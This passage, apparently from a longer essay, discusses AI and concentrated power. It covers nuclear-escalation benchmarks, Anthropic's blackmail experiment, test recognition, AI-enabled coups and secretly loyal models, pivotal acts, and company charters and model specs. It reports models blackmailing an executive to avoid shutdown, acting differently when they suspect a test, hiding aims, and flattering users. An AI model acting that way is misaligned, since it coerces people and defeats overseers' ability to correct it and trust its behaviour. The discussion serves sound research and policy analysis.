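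Models give much milder answers when the questions are less like a game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise real countries in 151 situations written by experts in international relations, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the situations about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike between 8% and 23% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which always launched for Touchent when Alpha was losing or level, chose no escalation in 58% of its answers and a nuclear strike in only 1.9%.

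These answers were not very stable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question about escalation five times, with the options in a different order each time, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. Seven of the eight models were most willing to choose nuclear options when advising North Korea. A side constraint against nuclear threats would not depend on which country the model was advising, though some of this variation may be sensible, since countries differ in what they can do and what they have to fear.

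### Blackmail

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. Each model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Many models blackmailed him by threatening to expose the affair, which is plainly coercion. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

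None of these models had overwhelming power. Each was about to be shut down and had one piece of leverage, so the test shows what a model will do when it is cornered. In a control version, the models still knew the secret but didn't resort to blackmail when nobody threatened to replace them and the firm's plans did not conflict with their goals.

Critics pointed out that the story left the model few other ways to save itself and practically gave it the secret. Later in 2025, Francesca Gomez tested this by letting ten models raise concerns through a channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. Blackmail fell from about 39% of runs to about 1%. This supports the pacifist reply that an agent needs force less when it has more peaceful alternatives, at least when its own survival is at stake.

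Anthropic reported in 2026 that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had blackmailed anyone in the original test. Training on examples of good behaviour in similar situations helped only a little. Examples that also explained why the behaviour was right helped much more, which is some evidence that the models learned something broader than how to pass one test.

It is hard to tell how much broader, because the models may recognise the test. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said it thought the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it said it was probably being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to recognise tests, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common.

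This brings back the problem of untested restraint. A model that plays a king or a nuclear state has no real power over anyone, while the people running the experiment can retrain it or switch it off. If it suspects this, it has a reason to behave well that would disappear if it held real power. Suspicion could also make it behave worse, since a model that thinks it is playing a board game has little reason to spare imaginary people. Both effects could occur in the same experiment, and researchers can't yet measure either well enough to correct for it.

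## Power concentration and the promises of those building AI

Researchers can switch off a model that plays a cruel king. It would be much harder to stop a person who controlled millions of capable models and told them to take over a country. Many people who work on AI risk think nobody should ever be in that position, however good their principles. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate.
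2. AI systems could replace those people and obey one person or a small group.
3. Everyone else would then have no protection except the ruler's own principles.
4. Such principles are unreliable.
5. So societies should prevent anyone from gathering that much power.

### The people a ruler needs

In August 1991 senior Soviet officials sent tanks into Moscow and tried to take over the government. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Such refusals are uncommon. Stalin had little trouble finding people to run his camps, and Kaunda's soldiers obeyed him. So using AI in place of these people would remove the chance that they refuse, which is a weak protection but sometimes the last one people have.

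*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could make a coup possible. Leaders might openly make AI systems loyal to themselves. Suppose an army buys robot soldiers in a hurry during a crisis, and the makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The robots might then carry out an illegal order from the head of state, even though nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

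The head of an AI company who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI systems could also tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on, and some of its successors might end up controlling an army's drones. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models that hide their aims until they can act on them.

Finally, a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, hack into the army's robots, or find weaknesses in a constitution. They might not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces could not intervene.

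A calculation with invented numbers shows why replacing people with AI matters. Suppose a president needs ten commanders to carry out an illegal order, and each has an 80% chance of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten obey is about 11%. If the same units are commanded by ten copies of one AI model that also has an 80% chance of obeying, the copies will probably all make the same choice, so the president's chance of success is close to 80%.

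By the same calculation, AI could also strengthen the protection against illegal orders. If the makers train the model to obey such orders only 1% of the time, the president is less likely to get them carried out than he was with human commanders. Whether AI removes the old protection therefore depends on who trains the models and what they train them to refuse.

The historical cases and experiments give good reason to doubt a ruler's principles. They don't show that nearly everyone fails, but the argument doesn't depend on that. If a ruler could use AI to stay in power indefinitely, even a 10% chance that he would turn to coercion would be a 10% chance of a tyranny that might never end. Republican political theorists object to unchecked power even when a kind ruler holds it, so their objection doesn't depend on doubting his principles. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* gives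 a narrower definition, which counts concentrated power as harmful only when its holders use it to disempower others.

### How likely it is

Power is still fairly widely spread. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. AI computing capacity is much more concentrated, with three companies controlling over two-thirds of the world's total.

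*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would put the overall risk at about 11.5%, plus whatever risk they see if either fails.

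Heads of government are involved in most of the 23%. In the most likely routes, an autocracy gains the lead in AI over democratic countries, or an elected leader allies with a top AI company. Routes in which a company's leader acts without a head of government add up to only about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

These figures are very rough. As nonplus explains, they combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The comparison between routes is probably more useful than the total. If that comparison is even roughly right, a company's promise not to seize power covers about a third of the danger, and a promise not to help a president seize it may matter just as much.

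Power could also concentrate without a coup. 80,000 Hours interviewed Hadshar about a future in which Americans keep voting and the candidate who offers them the most generous benefits wins. Behind the scenes, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Voters go along because they are getting rich. These oligarchs need not threaten anyone, so they could follow a non-coercion principle throughout.

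### If attack is easier than defence

Some people who accept that absolute rulers are dangerous still think that one actor, or a very small group, should control the most advanced AI. They expect such AI to make it cheap to design weapons that nobody can defend against, such as engineered diseases. Threats of retaliation can restrain a few governments but are unlikely to restrain thousands of groups, some of them suicidal. The cost of training a given AI system falls every year, which lets more people train one. The longer governments wait, the more people they will have to watch, and the more intrusively.

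The table shows how much this argument depends on the balance between attack and defence. Its figures are calculated using a 0.1% chance, chosen only for illustration, that each actor with such a weapon will use it in a given year.

| Actors with the weapon | Share of attacks that defences stop | Chance of catastrophe within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | None | 86% |
| 200 | 99% | 2% |
| 3 | None | 3% |
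| 1 | None | 1% |

If nothing stops the attacks, the chance of catastrophe is 86%, and a single controller looks attractive even with a 30% chance of becoming a tyrant. If defences stop 99% of the attacks, the controller is by far the greater risk. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and the answer may differ between kinds of weapon, since software is easier to repair than a human body. Even good defences against most weapons would not fully answer the argument for a single controller, because one undefended route to catastrophe might be enough.

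People who favour concentration also argue that it might turn out well for nearly everyone. If AI makes the people in charge thousands of times richer, they could give everyone else a comfortable life for a tiny share of their wealth, and only some of them would have to be willing. This is plausible, and it makes mass starvation less likely than some accounts of AI-based dictatorship suggest. But everyone else would depend on the rulers' goodwill, and rulers who fed everyone well could still imprison anyone who annoyed them.

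The argument also supports less than people sometimes claim. To keep dangerous AI from spreading, someone must control the chips and laboratories that could produce it. That is a great deal of power, but several countries could share it and inspect each other, much as they do with nuclear material. AI hardware is concentrated in a few companies, which makes inspection easier but also makes it easier for one government to take over the whole supply.

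### Pivotal acts

Some people have considered policing AI development by force, without waiting for governments to agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies AI risk, use the term "pivotal act" for a drastic step that the first group with powerful AI could take to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky's usual example is having an AI destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He has said that this example shows roughly how much power the act would take and is not his real proposal.

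Destroying the chips would be coercion on an enormous scale. Most of their owners threaten nobody, so the defensive form of the principle would not permit it. The goal of minimising harm might require it, for the same reason that it required the powerful neighbour to lock up 100 men to stop about 25 raiders.

In April 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that even planning such an act does damage. A laboratory that intends to impose its will on the world gives rivals and governments a reason to race it or attack it, and gives its own staff a reason to distrust colleagues who are willing to do this. He also thought the usual justification was mistaken, because even if the world needs a drastic change to survive, it doesn't follow that one laboratory has to force that change on everyone. The laboratory could show other people the danger and let governments enforce the rules.

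Defenders of pivotal acts replied that governments would be too slow. They pointed to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Governments did not ban it worldwide even after COVID had killed millions of people and many scientists suspected a laboratory leak. This is a good reason not to assume that governments will act in time, but it is weaker evidence that they would do nothing about AI. People disagreed about whether such research had caused the pandemic, and an AI disaster might have a more obvious cause.

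Critch's point about rivals holds whether or not governments are competent. A group planning a pivotal act is weak for years before it can carry one out, and others can stop it during that time. So it has a reason to hide its intentions, which makes everyone's public promises less believable, even those of groups with no such plan.

### The ring

Other critics compare a single dominant AI project to the One Ring in J.R.R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. The Ring gives its owner the power to rule the world, and it corrupts people who try to use it for good. Several of the wisest characters refuse it because they fear what they would do with it.

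In the novel, the Ring has an evil will of its own, which AI need not have. The people who make the comparison offer a more ordinary explanation of how power corrupts. Most people behave decently partly because they live among others of similar strength, whose help and good opinion they need. This dependence corrects them when they start to go wrong. Someone with overwhelming power no longer depends on others in this way, so small faults can grow. An organisation that is about to gain such power may also attract people who want to control it.

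On this view, even a project with excellent aims wrongs other people by suddenly leaving them dependent on the goodwill of those running it. Starting one may still be justified, since the alternatives could be worse. But people who felt reluctant would be more likely to look for alternatives first, and to notice if they later began to justify terrible things as necessary for safety.

The comparison with the Ring is least helpful for thinking about refusal. Tolkien's heroes can destroy the Ring so that nobody has it, but a company that declines to build powerful AI leaves the work to its competitors, much as the anarchists of Barcelona left the government to their rivals. The novel also gives little reason to trust sincere people. Frodo carries the Ring because he doesn't want to rule anyone, yet he claims it for himself at the last moment, and it is destroyed only by accident.

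### What OpenAI has promised

The leaders of AI companies have made public promises about power for years. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

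The Charter also promises that if another project that shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. Keeping this promise would require a major sacrifice from the company, but OpenAI decides whether another project qualifies, and it has never said that one does.

In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a new list of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), in which he promises to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". He wants democratic processes, not laboratories alone, to settle the key decisions about AI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) observes that the new text is more political than the Charter. The text does not repeat the Charter's promise to stop competing. Altman says only that OpenAI expects it will sometimes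 need to collaborate with other AGI projects.

Altman names nobody who could hold OpenAI to these principles. He also expects them to change, and promises to be open about when, how and why. For example, he says OpenAI might someday have to trade some of people's empowerment for more "resilience", meaning protection against the dangers of AI. He is honest to say so, but this is the exception that matters most here, because protection against dangerous AI is the main reason people give for letting one actor police everyone else.

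OpenAI made all these promises before anyone had overwhelming power. A company would have good reason to publish them whether it meant to share power or keep it, since they are easy to make and reassure regulators, customers and staff. Patell and Guest found the same problem with signals between states that are easy to send. So the promises are weak evidence about what OpenAI's leaders would do with overwhelming power.

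These promises are more useful as a record. Those in power can keep a principle's words while changing what they mean, and a dated public text makes that harder to hide. If OpenAI one day controlled most of the world's AI and said that this was not an undue concentration of power, people could ask whether anyone reading its Charter in 2018 would have agreed.

### Rules for the models

Companies also write rules for their models and train the models to follow them. These rules could matter more than an executive's promise, because a model that refuses to help with a coup deprives the organisers of their workforce.

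Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. It tells Claude never to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. The reasoning is close to Forethought's. People who grabbed power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands". To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether it uses fair methods such as winning elections, whether courts and the press can still check it, and whether its backers are hiding it. Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse power it should not have, and to cooperate with people who oversee its power or take it away.

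The absolute rules in the constitution are side constraints, so Claude must not help a would-be dictator but has no duty to stop him by any means available. Anthropic points out that Claude can always obey all of these rules at once by declining to act.

Anthropic also tells Claude not to resist retraining or shutdown. If the company engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude could withdraw its help, but it should not lie, sabotage anything or escape, because nobody can yet check an AI's values well enough to trust it to overrule people. This seems right for now, but it would let someone who controlled Anthropic's training respond to Claude's refusal by retraining it until it agreed. And since copies of Claude share their training, they might all stop refusing at once.

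OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out the company's rules for its models, says that humanity should control how people use AI. In it, the company also promises not to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance, for undermining human autonomy or for eroding participation in civic life. A separate rule tells the models not to pursue goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or gathering resources. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that even benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal and not the model's. A model without grand aims is less likely to take over the world for the world's own good, but what it does depends more on the people directing it.

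OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the change as a way to help models use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026) found in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the company's firmest limits had not changed. The new version tells models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and warns them against privately deciding "what future society should choose", because that would replace people's judgment with their own.

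Two smaller additions address problems that came up earlier. One forbids a model from getting around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. Omohundro expected an AI with a revulsion against some act to build another agent to do it, and the Pennsylvania assembly let its governor buy the gunpowder. Under the other, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when it seems to be in a test or simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. If models followed this rule reliably, their behaviour in tests would be better evidence of how they would behave with real power.

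AI models may not reliably follow the rules their developers publish for them. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully meet the new rules in its Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) reported significant gaps between what several developers promise in such documents and what their models do. In April 2025, for example, an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users so much that OpenAI withdrew the update. OpenAI had not wanted this and noticed it within days. A failure that showed up only when someone tried to stage a coup would be much harder to catch in time.

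### Who could enforce the promises

The companies mostly enforce these rules on themselves. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) relays OpenAI's account of how it writes the rules, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Anthropic says in the constitution that it has internal mechanisms to keep its official channels from training or using Claude in harmful ways. Outsiders can't easily judge whether these mechanisms would restrain the company's own leaders.

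OpenAI and Anthropic both set up unusual boards. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI, and Anthropic created a trust whose members own no shares in the company and could choose most of its directors. In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought doubts that such arrangements would be enough, because corporate boards were not designed to control political power and have not been tested at it. A chief executive with a superintelligence might outwit the board or persuade it to join him.

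OpenAI's board has already tried once to restrain its chief executive. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Although the board had the legal power to remove him, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, which could have ruined the company, and he was back within five days.

This episode fits the claim that leaders depend on their staff, though here the dependence did not protect the board's authority. That dependence may also be disappearing. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 90% of its code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Engineers still supervise that work, so they could still refuse. But a walkout would threaten a company much less if it could carry on without them, whichever side they took.

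Governments have not filled the gap. On 29 September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House, and President Trump signed it too. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, criticises it for leaving audits to the companies' own boards and giving no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Because the commitment is only morally binding, the public still has only the signers' principles to rely on, which is the problem that the argument for keeping power dispersed started from.

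Forethought recommends stronger measures. Outside experts would examine models and their training data for secret loyalties, several independent groups would have access to the strongest systems, and armies would buy AI from more than one supplier. Companies would protect their models from their own senior executives as well as from spies. A leader might dismantle some of these protections, but he could not remove them all alone, and he would have to start before he was strong enough to do as he liked. Leaders who don't yet know who will end up with the most power have a selfish reason to agree to these measures, since each might otherwise end up under someone else's control.

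### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

The power might also go to the AI systems themselves, with their makers' approval. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. They reason that once an AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone else, it becomes irrational, and perhaps wrong, to insist on human control. They compare handing over authority to letting cars drive themselves once they are safer than human drivers.

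Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, Amodei suggested that AI systems might one day distribute economic resources, perhaps following values derived from humans. He had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

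Rivals disagreed without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, rejected any "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he would not hand governing to AI, but he said more autonomy in tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug could save many lives. He accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report, according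 to Castro.

The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggested. Meta and OpenAI also sell systems that act on their own, and Amodei's rivals have not said which tasks people should refuse to give such systems. All three men were speaking while their companies competed for customers and faced a public that distrusts AI, so their statements are weak evidence of what they would do if they succeeded in building a superintelligence.

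Amodei's distinction is clear for driving and for making laws, but many decisions fall between the two. An AI that decides who receives money is doing what governments do now. An AI that advises every minister might come to govern in practice even if the ministers still sign every decision, especially if they learn that overruling it usually goes badly.

It may be more useful to ask whether people could reverse a decision. In its constitution, Anthropic treats giving AI irrevocable power over important matters as a much bigger step than letting it do more work unsupervised, and says it wants to avoid such choices for now where possible. This test would allow driverless cars and rule out a permanent AI government. It also has to cover gradual changes. For example, a hospital that uses an AI system to diagnose patients can cancel the contract only while there are still doctors who could do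 the work.
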